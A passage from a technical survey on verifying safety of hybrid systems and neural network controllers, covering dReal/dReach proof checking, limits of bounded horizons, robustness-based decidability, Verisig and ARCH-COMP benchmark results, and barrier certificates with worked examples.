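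In *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) report one such error, which they encountered while building dReal. With upward rounding switched on, the standard C library in Ubuntu 12.10 returned a value above 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592), whose true value is about −0.65.

To fix this, they had the solver write out a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. The proof records how the solver split and pruned the boxes. Each branch ends in an elementary claim that a constraint cannot hold anywhere in a particular small box. The checker tests these claims with basic interval arithmetic. If it can't confirm one, it splits the box and has the solver produce a more detailed proof.

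They tried this on 916 inequalities from a project to verify the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest way to stack spheres. dReal returned unsat for 107 of them within five minutes each, and the checker validated 72 of those answers. The other 35 lack a checked proof, though they are not known to be wrong. Checking could also take much longer than solving. For one formula, the solver took 1.7 seconds and the checker took 204. Hitarth, Codel and colleagues (2024), in *Extending DRAT to SMT*, also warn that generating proofs can add significant overhead for solvers of this general kind.

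Gao and colleagues list benchmark formulas that contain polynomials, roots and trigonometric functions but no differential equations. A reachability formula for a continuous machine has a differential equation in every flow, so the benchmark results don't show that the method works for dReach. Kong and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the tool could supply a logical proof with an "unreachable" answer, but described such proofs as "partial, for now".

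There is little sign that this has changed. dReal's code repository lists an option for printing a solution after a delta-sat answer but none for printing a proof after unsat. Its installation instructions use version 4.21.06.2, which was still the version offered on the Python Package Index in October 2026. The version number suggests a June 2021 release. The project has had some upkeep since, as builds for Python 3.10 and 3.11 arrived later and the instructions cover Ubuntu 22.04. gitmoss.fyi's *dReal* (2025), a software directory entry, marks the solver "Not Maintained". This is weak evidence, since the entry also credits dReal to a university in Linz, although the group that introduced it was at Carnegie Mellon.

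## Why does a longer horizon not become safety for all time?

A user who gets a "safe" answer at one bound can raise k or M and run dReach again. Each new answer covers more jumps or more time, but still only up to a limit. Unbounded safety means that Reach(k, M) is false for every k and every M, and showing this for finitely many bounds doesn't imply it for the rest.

A counter that starts at 0, goes up by 1 at every jump, and has 1,000 as its only unsafe value first becomes unsafe at the 1,000th jump, so a check of 999 jumps finds no failure. For any depth chosen in advance, the same counter with a larger unsafe value can fail after the check ends. *Bounded Model Checking of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Giorgetti, Pappas and Bemporad, 2005) makes the general point that when the formula for k steps has no solution, this does not rule out failures that take longer.

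### A controller that fails after five minutes

Suppose a machine has one state variable, x, and moves at whatever speed the controller commands, so x' = u. The designer wants u = x² and trains a network to produce it. The machine starts at x = −1, and every state with x ≥ 1 is unsafe. Under the intended law, the position is x(t) = −1/(1 + t), which rises towards 0 but never reaches it, so the machine stays safe forever.

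Now suppose that training leaves a constant error of 0.0001, so that the network outputs x² + 0.0001. At x = 0, where the intended speed is zero, the learned machine still creeps forward at 0.0001 per second. With ε = 0.01, its equation is x' = x² + ε². The time it takes to travel from −1 to 1 is the integral of dx/(x² + ε²) between those points:

T = (1/ε)(arctan(1/ε) − arctan(−1/ε)) = (2/ε) arctan(1/ε)

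For ε = 0.01, this time is 200 × arctan(100), or about 312 seconds. Until then, the position is x(t) = ε tan(εt − arctan(1/ε)).

| Time (s) | Intended position | Learned position |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 156 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| 300 | −0.003 | 0.076 |
| 310 | −0.003 | 0.316 |
| 312.16 | −0.003 | 1.000 |

The learned machine spends about 294 of its 312 seconds within 0.1 of zero. A check with M = 300 correctly returns "safe", but adding thirteen seconds would reverse the answer. The tolerance does not help detect this. With δ = 0.001, the weakened model gets no further than about 0.08 in a single flow of 300 seconds, so the solver must return "safe".

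A better fit delays the failure but does not prevent it. For a small positive error ε, the crossing time is close to π/√ε − 2 seconds, which is about 52 minutes for an error of 10⁻⁶ and nearly nine hours for 10⁻⁸. For any horizon, a small enough positive error lets the machine pass the check and fail later. A real network's error would vary with x, but the machine would still eventually fail if its speed stayed positive all the way from −1 to 1. With an error of −0.0001, however, the machine settles at x = −0.01 and stays safe forever.

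### When a finite depth is enough

For a system with finitely many states, a check to some finite depth can settle whether the system is safe for all time. Giorgetti and colleagues define a completeness threshold as a horizon k* such that safety up to k* implies safety forever.

A shortest path to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice, because cutting out the loop would give a shorter path. In a model with eight states, any reachable unsafe state is therefore at most seven steps away. More generally, a checker can stop at the length of the longest path without a repeated state, called the recurrence diameter. A solver can find this length by checking, for each k in turn, whether there is a path of k steps with no repeated state.

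With a continuous state, a path can go on forever without repeating. A ball that loses speed at each bounce never returns to an earlier state, so the system's recurrence diameter is infinite. Rounding the state to computer precision would make the number of states finite, but still much too large to help. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and a controller running ten times a second would need about 58 billion years to visit them all.

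Every model trivially has a completeness threshold, which is 0 if the model is safe and the depth of the first failure if it isn't. The threshold is hard to compute without already knowing whether the model is safe, and no program can compute it for every learned controller. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running Schilling and Zimmermann's whole-number network up to the computed threshold.

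Replacing the continuous part with a finite model does not always make it possible to prove safety for all time. Giorgetti and colleagues built such a model of a system that adjusts the height of a car's chassis, so that an ordinary finite-state checker could analyse the system. Each state of the model is a history of modes up to a chosen horizon N. With three modes and N = 7, there can be up to 3⁷, or 2,187, states. The model is finite only because N is fixed, and a longer horizon needs new states.

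Other stopping rules, such as k-induction or checking that a reachable set lies inside an earlier one, need an extra argument as well as depth.

### What extra depth costs

Since depth alone never finishes the job, it matters how far a user can afford to go. The 2014 experiments by Gao and colleagues include two models that they ran at two depths each:

| Model | Jumps | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball with drag | 10 | 8.1 |
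| Bouncing ball with drag | 20 | 39.2 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 7 | 10.5 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 23 | 135.3 |

For the ball, doubling the number of jumps multiplied the time by almost five. For the heart model, about three times as many jumps took 13 times as long.

Two measurements per model are too few to show how the solving time grows at greater depths. Checking 599 jumps, which is one minute for the sampled car, would take a day or two if the ball's solving time grew as a power of the depth, but more than 10⁴¹ seconds if it grew exponentially. Gao and colleagues proved only that the worst case is exponential.

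All four runs returned delta-sat, so they don't measure how long a "safe" answer takes. A solver can stop as soon as it finds one candidate trajectory, but to return unsat it has to eliminate every possibility. Unsat does not always take longer, though. On the quadcopter at depth 3, the unsat run took 2.8 seconds and the delta-sat run 13.8. On one variant of the heart model, also at depth 3, unsat took 5.2 seconds and delta-sat 2.8. The deepest unsat result in these experiments, for an electronic oscillator at depth 11, took just under a second. Presumably the solver finds some contradictions early in the search. The time for a complete "safe" answer is the sum of the times for every depth from 0 to k.

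*A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (Kundu, Sarkar and Ray, 2025) reports more recent timings for dReach, on models of objects moving through a grid whose cells have different dynamics. dReach found the unsafe trajectory in 22.9 seconds with two objects and a bound of 6 jumps, but exceeded the 16 GB memory limit with three objects and a bound of 9.

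The third object also raises the number of combined modes from 81 to 729, so depth is not the only cause there. Kundu and colleagues also ran dReach on a filtered oscillator with the depth fixed at 3. It took 1.1 seconds with 6 variables and 12.2 seconds with 18, and it failed with an error at 66.

### Why enclosures widen with time

A longer flow makes the proof harder, even without jumps. To prove that no trajectory is unsafe, the solver computes boxes guaranteed to contain every possible state and advances them in small steps. Each step starts from the whole previous box, including the parts that no real trajectory occupies.

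If the dynamics turn a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the original. When an interval method computes a new box from the previous one at each step, the true square is back where it began after eight steps, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. In *Termination Analysis of Safety Verification for Non-linear Robust Hybrid Systems*, Z. She mentions this "wrapping effect" as a problem for interval methods.

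Errors in following the differential equation also build up. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, use a standard bound for a computation that advances in steps of length h:

new bound = (1 + hℓ) × old bound + ℓmh²/2

Here m is the highest speed in the region, and ℓ is the most the speed can change per unit of distance. For the slow-escape machine between −1 and 1, m is about 1 and ℓ is 2. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the bound is 0.003 after one second and about 11 after five, which exceeds the region's width. Keeping it below 1 for 300 seconds would require steps shorter than 10⁻²⁶⁰ seconds.

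Practical tools do much better because they can use the value of ℓ near the machine's current position instead of the worst value anywhere. In the example, errors shrink as the machine slows down towards x = 0, then grow by a factor of about 10,000 between x = 0 and x = 1, which is the ratio of the speeds at those points. An error of 0.00001 at x = 0 therefore becomes an error of roughly 0.1 at x = 1.

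Wide boxes make a "safe" answer harder to obtain but never make it wrong, since they still contain every real trajectory. If a box overlaps the unsafe set, the solver has to split the starting box and try again, and it may not finish. Gao and colleagues report this for a system of three differential equations with a few quadratic terms. The package that dReach used to enclose solutions "blows up" on the system, and dReach did not finish in reasonable time, although another tool, Flow*, enclosed the solutions tightly.

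### Unlimited time for robust systems

Despite these obstacles, an algorithm can in many cases decide whether a system is safe for all time. The system must be robust, which roughly means that a small enough change to it does not change whether it is safe.

Ratschan's *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* (2014) proved this for a very general class of hybrid systems in continuous time. "Quasi-decidable" means that the algorithm is guaranteed to stop on every robust problem but may run forever on others. This guarantee covers both safe and unsafe systems, whereas Ratschan's earlier *Safety Verification of Non-linear Hybrid Systems is Quasi-Semidecidable* (2010) covered only robust systems that are safe. The idea goes back at least to Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999), which gave a method for linear and polynomial systems that can fail only where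 safety depends on the complete absence of noise.

Ratschan (2017), in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that this covers the cases that matter, because engineers usually design systems to be robust. That is reasonable to expect of a controller built with explicit margins, but less obvious for a trained network, since training doesn't by itself provide a margin. The intended law x' = x² is safe but not robust, because any positive constant error eventually moves the machine to x = 1.

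This law also shows why robustness at every finite horizon does not imply robustness for unlimited time. Up to time T, the machine tolerates any constant error below about (π/(T + 2))². This bound is about 0.0001 for 300 seconds and 10⁻⁸ for nearly nine hours. Each finite horizon has a positive margin, but the margins shrink towards zero as T grows, so no positive margin works for all time.

A similar difficulty appears in logic. Abou El Wafa and Platzer describe hybrid systems in a language where claims must use strict inequalities (x > 0) and assumptions non-strict ones (x ≥ 0), so a small change in the state cannot make a true claim false. They proved that every true statement in their reachability fragment has a formal proof, even if the statement sets no limit on the time or number of loops a system may take to reach a goal.

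The fragment restricts safety statements much more heavily. They cannot contain loops, and every continuous motion in them needs a limit in space and time. This is because "x is safe after any number of repetitions of x := x + 1" amounts to a statement about all natural numbers, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind. Similarly, *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) includes a time limit T in its definition of a robust safety property but not in its definition of a robust reachability property.

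The difficulty of the robust problem depends on how much disturbance the system tolerates. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) covers systems that move in steps, from x to f(x), with no limit on the number of steps. In the disturbed version, each step may land anywhere within ε of f(x). The system is robust if, for all points x and y, y is reachable from x exactly when it is reachable, to within ε, under every disturbance ε > 0.

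Under this assumption reachability is decidable, because two searches can run in parallel. One follows the exact trajectory until it reaches y. The other tries smaller and smaller disturbances until it finds one under which y is unreachable. Robustness guarantees that one of them will end.

The complexity result needs stronger assumptions:

- The system must be "polynomially robust". For points that take n digits to write down, a disturbance of 2 to the power −q(n) must already give the exact answer, where q is a polynomial.
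- The function f must be computable in polynomial time.
- It must also be Lipschitz, which means that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor.
- The states must lie in a closed box with rational corners.

Earlier work had shown that the problem can then be solved in polynomial memory. Blanc proved that it is also as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory, so it is PSPACE-complete. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is PSPACE-complete even when f combines only addition, subtraction, division by 2 or 3, and tanh, all of which a tanh network can compute.

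The proof also shows why the classic undecidability argument fails here. Blanc stores the contents of a computer's memory as digits of a real number. With S memory cells, different contents are at least 4⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ apart, so a small enough disturbance cannot cause one to be mistaken for another. With unlimited memory, the gap shrinks toward zero, as it does when Henzinger and colleagues store a counter as (1/2)ⁿ.

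Blanc's definition is demanding because it applies to every pair of points. Under the rule x → x/2, for example, the exact trajectory from x = 1 never reaches 0 but comes within any positive ε of it. Read literally, the definition therefore counts even this system, which settles towards 0, as not robust. Ratschan's condition concerns only the safety question at hand, so it better suits controllers that settle towards a target.

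Under another definition, an automaton is robust if, whenever it accepts a run, it also accepts all runs close enough to it. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) recounts an earlier proof that reachability stays undecidable even for these automata.

*Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems in Euclidean Space* (Neumann, 2025) gives an algorithm that can stop with an answer that holds for all time. It tests whether a point ever leaves a given set when a continuous function f is applied to it repeatedly. The algorithm covers the point's path with small cubes. If the cubes for some step lie entirely outside the set, the point escapes. If the collection of cubes stops growing while it is still inside the set, the point never leaves. If neither happens, the algorithm starts again with smaller cubes.

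Neumann proved that the algorithm stops on every robust problem. For a trapped point, the proof depends on a "robust invariant", a closed and bounded set that f maps into its own interior. If no such set inside the permitted region contains the point's path in its interior, arbitrarily small changes to f let the point escape.

The slow-escape machine fits this setting if one records its position once a second and caps the position at 2, which is already unsafe. From x = −1, the three versions of the law give these results:

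| Speed | What happens | Does the algorithm stop? |
|---|---|---|
| x² + 0.0001 | Passes 1 by second 313 | Yes, with "escapes" |
| x² | Stays below 0 forever | No |
| x² − 0.0001 | Settles at −0.01 | Yes, with "trapped" |

In the middle row, the recorded positions are −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on. Any closed set that contains them also contains 0. A robust invariant would have to contain 0 in its interior, so it would also contain some positive positions, but every positive position grows until it is unsafe. In the last row, the interval from −2 to 0 is a robust invariant because, one second later, every point in it lies between about −0.67 and −0.0001.

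## What has been shown about neural controllers within a finite horizon?

Researchers have proved that several neural controllers meet their requirements for a limited time, usually a few seconds. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) did this by translating a trained network into a hybrid automaton, so that existing reachability tools could analyse the network together with the machine it controls. They name dReach as one such tool but used Flow* in their published experiments.

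### A network as a hybrid automaton

The translation works for networks that use the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), or the closely related tanh. The sigmoid's slope depends only on its own value, since σ' = σ(1 − σ). To obtain σ(x) for a fixed input x, Ivanov and colleagues let a variable g follow the equation

g' = x g(1 − g), g(0) = 0.5

for one unit of artificial time. The solution is g(t) = σ(tx), so g ends at σ(x). If x is 2, for example, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.88.

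Each layer of the network becomes a mode, and one extra mode starts the evaluation, so a network with L layers (counting the output layer) gives L + 1 modes. If each hidden layer has N neurons, the automaton needs 2N variables, because each neuron has a variable g and a weighted input x. The layers can share these variables because the automaton evaluates one layer at a time. It also needs a clock t and a variable u for the output.

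The paper illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. With inputs of 2 and 1, the evaluation goes as follows:

1. The first jump computes the weighted inputs, 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 and 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2, which both equal 0.9. It also sets each neuron's g to 0.5 and the clock to 0.
2. The automaton stays in the hidden layer's mode for one unit of time, while each g rises to about 0.711.
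3. The last jump sets u to 3 × 0.711 + 5 × 0.711, or about 5.69.

The paper's general construction contains the kind of error that can leave a model without trajectories. The last jump does not reset the clock, which equals 1 at that point, but the output mode's invariant requires t ≤ 0. If variables keep their values unless a jump resets them, the automaton as printed can never enter its output mode. Resetting the clock to 0 fixes this. The experiments evidently ran on a working version, since the paper plots the network's outputs and the resulting positions of a car.

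Ivanov and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, an algorithm can always determine whether the outputs of a network with one hidden layer satisfy a given property for all inputs in a given set. For more layers, the exact question is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. The delta-weakened question is decidable without assuming the conjecture, because the automaton meets the conditions of the theorem by Gao and colleagues.

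That theorem requires a bound on the number of jumps and on time. The bound doesn't limit the result for a single evaluation of the network, because the output is ready after L jumps and one unit of time in each hidden layer. In the closed loop, the network and the plant take turns indefinitely, so the theorem covers only a finite number of turns.

### What the Verisig experiments proved

Flow* computes an enclosure of all the states a model can reach, using polynomials with error intervals. If the enclosure avoids the unsafe states, the model is safe up to the horizon, but an overlap doesn't show whether the model is safe or unsafe.

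The first case study was Mountain Car, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. An underpowered car starts at rest in a valley and has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. At each step, its position p and velocity v change as follows:

p → p + v, v → v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The network has two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output that keeps the command u between −1 and 1. The car receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1u² at each step. The usual standard for solving the problem is an average reward of at least 90 over 100 trials.

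Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They divided the range into 13 intervals and succeeded on 12, which together cover −0.59 to −0.4. They proved that the car reaches the goal within 100 steps from ten of these intervals, and within 109 and 112 steps from the other two. Since each step reduces the reward by at most 0.1, reaching the goal within 100 steps guarantees a reward of at least 90. Each successful proof took between 8 and 24 minutes, and all twelve took about three hours in total.

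The proof failed on the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, and a run from −0.6 earned only 88. The car still climbed the hill, but since it lost 12 points, it must have taken roughly 120 steps or more. The usual test averages results over random starts, and only about one start in twenty falls in that interval, so the test could easily miss this weakness.

In the second case study, a quadrotor must follow a planned path past obstacles. Six variables describe its position and velocity relative to the plan. At each step, a network with two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons chooses one of eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. The quadrotor may start anywhere in a horizontal square 10 cm wide, with the other four variables at zero.

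Ivanov and colleagues divided this square into 16 smaller ones. For each, they proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the plan along each axis, which keeps it clear of the obstacles. This proof covers 30 control steps, although they state their general problem for all t ≥ 0. The 16 runs took about seven and a half hours in total. Flow* had to follow every sequence of actions the network might output, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

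In the same paper, Verisig's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers, up to ten, while that of a method based on integer programming grew exponentially. But this test covered only a single evaluation of each network, so it does not show how fast the running time of a closed-loop proof grows.

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) applied Verisig to a small racing car that steers through hallways using laser distance measurements. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Each laser ray makes verification harder, because a slight change in the car's position can make the ray hit a different wall, and Verisig has to follow both possibilities.

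Verisig verified seven of the twelve controllers that used 21 sensor rays. Of the two that used 41 rays, it verified one, except on two of its 100 starting intervals. It verified neither of the two that used 61 rays. The full sensor has 1,081 rays. The starting intervals were at most half a centimetre wide, and each took more than three hours on average to check for the 41-ray controller.

The group then drove the real car with verified controllers. After they covered the reflective surfaces in the hallway, about 90% of runs were safe, and faulty laser readings caused the remaining crashes. The car crashed more often in the unmodified hallway. The proofs assume correct distances to the walls, so they don't cover a car with faulty readings.

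### Jumps spent inside the network

Verisig's encoding would quickly reach dReach's limit on jumps. Each control period needs one jump from the plant into the network, L jumps through the network's modes, and one jump back to the plant. A network with two hidden layers and a linear output has L = 3, so each period needs five jumps.

Kong and colleagues offer a shorter route, since dReach accepts nonlinear formulas in jump conditions and resets. The modeller can write the whole network into one reset, as in the sampled car, and spend a single jump per control period. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the difference is large:

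| Encoding | Jumps per period | Time covered by 50 jumps | Jumps for one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in one jump | 1 | about 5 s | about 600 |
| Verisig, two hidden layers | 5 | about 1 s | about 3,000 |
| Verisig, nine hidden layers | 12 | about 0.4 s | about 7,200 |

dReach's default limit of three jumps could make a Verisig-style model look safe even though no network output has reached the plant. If the model starts with the plant in motion, the three jumps end in the second hidden layer of the network's first evaluation. A "safe" answer would then cover only the first 0.1 seconds of motion, under the initial command.

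The other setting is M, the time limit for each mode. Each hidden layer needs one full unit of artificial time, so if someone set M to 0.1 to match a control period of 0.1 seconds, no trajectory could complete even one evaluation of the network. Every formula deep enough to include the network's effect would then be unsat because no trajectory could reach that depth.

The encoding also adds variables. For the Mountain Car network there are 36 in total, with 2 × 16 for the neurons and one each for the clock, output, position and velocity. A formula for 50 jumps has 3,723 unknowns, compared with 55 in the ten-jump formula for the bouncing ball.

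Ivanov and colleagues reported that dReach could not handle more than a few dozen variables in the examples they tried, so they chose Flow*. They published no dReach results, and no other published study appears to report a dReach verdict on a neural controller. The delta-decidability theorem shows that such a check is possible in principle, but the existing proofs come from tools that work differently.

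### An interval solver and a neural pendulum controller

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) checked a network with two hidden layers that balances a pole on a moving cart. They used bounded model checking, the approach behind dReach, with the solver iSAT3, which narrows and splits intervals much as dReal does. Ivanov and colleagues published three years later, but they describe their paper as the first to verify properties of closed loops with deep neural controllers.

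iSAT3 does not support differential equations. Scheibler and colleagues therefore replaced the motion with a standard numerical approximation, the Runge–Kutta method, and had the network choose a new force every 20 milliseconds. They first wrote every arithmetic operation into the formula, which took more than 400 constraints for each control step. The solver ran into its 15-minute limit after only a few steps.

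They then added five functions to the solver. One computes the network's command as a single operation, and the other four compute the cart's and pole's next position, angle and velocities. This left the solver with five important variables per step instead of hundreds. For a simple property about which states the system can reach from a given range, the times were:

| Control steps | Time simulated | Original encoding | With added functions |
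|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 s | 660 s | 0.40 s |
| 4 | 0.08 s | over 900 s | 0.43 s |
| 100 | 2 s | out of memory | 5.9 s |
| 500 | 10 s | out of memory | 75 s |

The longest run needed 1,024-bit numbers, because rounding every interval outwards makes the intervals grow with each operation.

The second property they tested was whether the system can reach a particular set of states, which is closer to a real safety question. The largest depth reported for this property was 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds. The solver must work backwards from outputs to inputs, which the nested exponentials in the network make hard. dReal would probably have the same difficulty with a network written into a jump. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, notes that the problem was already challenging for networks with 26 nodes.

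Even a completed check would not prove that the physical model is safe, because Scheibler and colleagues did not bound the error of the Runge–Kutta approximation and checked only the states at the end of each step. They called the work a first step and concluded that it could handle only very basic safety properties. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) later gave iSAT, a solver in the same family, a dedicated way to narrow intervals through a sigmoid.

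### The 2026 benchmarks

The ARCH-COMP competition is a good guide to what current tools can do. In the 2026 round, described by Sasaki and colleagues, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted some or all of 12 benchmarks. dReach did not take part. The four tools bound the network's possible outputs directly and combine these bounds with an enclosure of the plant's motion, so extra network layers do not count toward a jump limit.

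The table shows some of the benchmarks. The width of an initial set is the difference between a variable's largest and smallest starting values, in the benchmark's units.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Width of initial set | Horizon (control steps) | Tools that proved the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 20 and 1 for the cars' positions, 0.2 for speeds | 5 s (50) | All four |
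| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 0.05 for position, 0.01 for angle and speed | 10 s (50) | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 0.01 for every variable | 3 s (30) | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.8 for six variables, 0 for the rest | 5 s (50) | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 0.2 for position, 0 for the rest | 6 s (30) | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
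| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | Same | 6 s (30) | All four |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 36 for position, 0.56 for velocity | 40 s (40) | None |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Not stated | 0.2 for position and angle, 0.1 for their rates | 10 s (500) | None |

For attitude control, the competition report contradicts itself about immrax, with a violation in its results table and a proof in the text.

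The longest horizon over which any tool proved a requirement for the full initial set was 20 seconds. The system was a cart on a spring, and a network steadies the cart by turning a weight inside it. The network acts once a second, so the proof covers only 20 decisions. No network in the competition had more than 1,000 neurons. The tools solved essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several of them.

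Some proofs apply only to a much smaller initial set. CORA verified the cart-pole after shrinking the range of each of its four variables to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor for ranges a hundred times narrower in six variables, which is a trillionth of the volume. CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the full quadrotor set. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to split the set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour.

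A missing proof does not mean that a controller is unsafe. On the docking benchmark, simulated spacecraft behaved well, but CORA's enclosure grew too large to prove the controller safe or unsafe. Other controllers did fail, including one for a model aeroplane, where three of the tools found violations. The violation JuliaReach found occurred within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds.

The navigation results suggest that training can make a controller easier to verify. Two networks of the same size steer the same robot around the same obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained to be robust, using whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds on the robust one. This is only one pair of networks, so it does not show how general the effect is.

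Changing a detail of the model can reverse a verification result. In the single-pendulum benchmark, a network has to bring a pendulum's angle to between 0 and 1 within half a second and keep it there for another half second. immrax supports only continuous feedback, and in that model the pendulum misses the deadline from one corner of the initial set. The other three tools modelled the network as acting every 0.05 seconds and proved that it succeeds. Both results are correct for their models, but only the second applies to a digital controller with that sampling period.

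A finite-horizon proof can also end before the danger has passed. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes from a speed of 32, and the tools prove that for five seconds the gap stays large enough. By the benchmark's equations, the front car is still moving at about 23 when the check ends and would take about 16 seconds in all to stop. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove some neural controllers safe without a time limit, and argue that the safety of cruise control must not depend on how long the trip lasts.

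The aircraft benchmark has a similar gap. Nine small networks advise a pilot who is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten one-second steps, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses from those that fit the advice. The tools analysed a simpler version in which the pilot follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

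Under the second rule, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the requirement for the slowest of four descent rates and found violations for the other three. But that rule accounts for only one step ahead, and a pilot who chose differently could get different advice from the networks later, so the proof does not cover every pilot. The check also covers only the first 10 of the 25 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation.

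## How does a barrier certificate give safety for all time?

A barrier certificate proves safety without following any trajectory, so the proof is not limited to a finite time horizon. The certificate is a function B that assigns every state a number, which is zero or less for initial states and greater than zero for unsafe ones. If B decreases along trajectories wherever it equals zero, no trajectory can go from an initial state to an unsafe one.

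### The conditions and the proof

For a closed loop x' = f(x), B must have a continuous gradient ∇B and meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 for every state x with B(x) = 0.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which B changes along the trajectory through x.

*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2022) gives a short proof that these conditions suffice, using the opposite sign convention for B. Suppose a trajectory starts in an initial state and B is positive at some later time t. Let s be the last moment before t when B was zero or less. Because B changes continuously, it is zero at s and positive just afterwards. But condition 3 makes B fall at s, so B is negative just afterwards. This is a contradiction, so B never becomes positive, and by condition 2 the trajectory never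 reaches an unsafe state.

The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant. The proof holds for any time t. Checking the conditions requires only the values of f at individual states, not a solution of the differential equation, so the conditions involve neither k nor M.

The inequality in condition 3 must be strict. Liu notes that the original version, from 2004, allowed a rate of zero and was unsound. The slow-escape machine, x' = x² + 0.0001, shows why. The function B = x³ is −1 at the start, x = −1, and at least 1 on the unsafe states, x ≥ 1. It equals zero only at x = 0, where its gradient, 3x², is also zero, so its rate of change there is zero. If condition 3 used "≤", B would therefore certify the machine as safe, even though it fails after five minutes.

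Two other versions of the condition are sound. Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, allow a rate of zero but require ∇B · f ≤ 0 throughout the region X under study, so B can never rise. Panja and Platzer (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, require ∇B · f ≤ λB throughout, for a fixed number λ. B starts at zero or less and stays there, because after time t it is at most e^(λt) times its starting value. For the slow-escape machine, x³ fails both versions.

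### A one-neuron controller

Suppose a machine drifts away from zero by itself, following x' = x + u, and a single tanh neuron steers it with u = −2 tanh(x). The closed loop is

x' = x − 2 tanh(x)

The machine starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and states with |x| ≥ 1.5 are unsafe. The candidate is B = x² − 1.

- On the initial states, B is at most 0.25 − 1 = −0.75.
- On the unsafe states, B is at least 2.25 − 1 = 1.25.
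- B is zero only at x = 1 and x = −1. Its rate of change is 2x(x − 2 tanh(x)), which at both points equals 2 − 4 tanh(1), or about −1.05.

All three conditions hold, so the machine stays between −1 and 1 forever. The third condition needed only one value of tanh.

The certificate covers only trajectories that start where B ≤ 0. A machine that starts at x = 2 has speed 2 − 2 tanh(2), or about 0.07, so it moves further away from 0. The neuron's command never exceeds 2 in size, so it can't overcome the drift at any larger x. The machine passes x = 3 after about 2.9 time units.

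A start outside the certified set can still be safe. From x = 1.2 the machine returns towards zero, and B = x² − 2 proves it, since B changes at a rate of about −1.03 on the boundary where B = 0. The turning point is near x = 1.915, where the neuron exactly cancels the drift.

### Room for the solver's tolerance

To check a candidate, a user asks dReal, for each of the three conditions, to find a state that violates it. All three queries must return unsat. A violation of the third condition, for example, is a state with B = 0 and ∇B · f ≥ 0. Delta-weakening turns B = 0 into |B| ≤ δ. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) points out that it also makes the difference between strict and non-strict inequalities unimportant.

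This weakening does no harm if every condition holds with some margin. But suppose the one-neuron machine could start anywhere with |x| ≤ 1. B = x² − 1 would still be a valid certificate, but it equals zero at the initial state x = 1. The weakened search for an initial state with B > 0 accepts any value above −δ, so x = 1 counts as a violation for every positive δ, and the solver may reject a correct certificate.

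In 2019, Gao, Kong and several co-authors proposed conditions with room built in. For a chosen ε > 0, B is a Type 1 ε-barrier function if

- B(x) ≤ −ε for every initial state x, and
- there is a number γ > 0 such that ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ −γ for every state x with B(x) = −ε.
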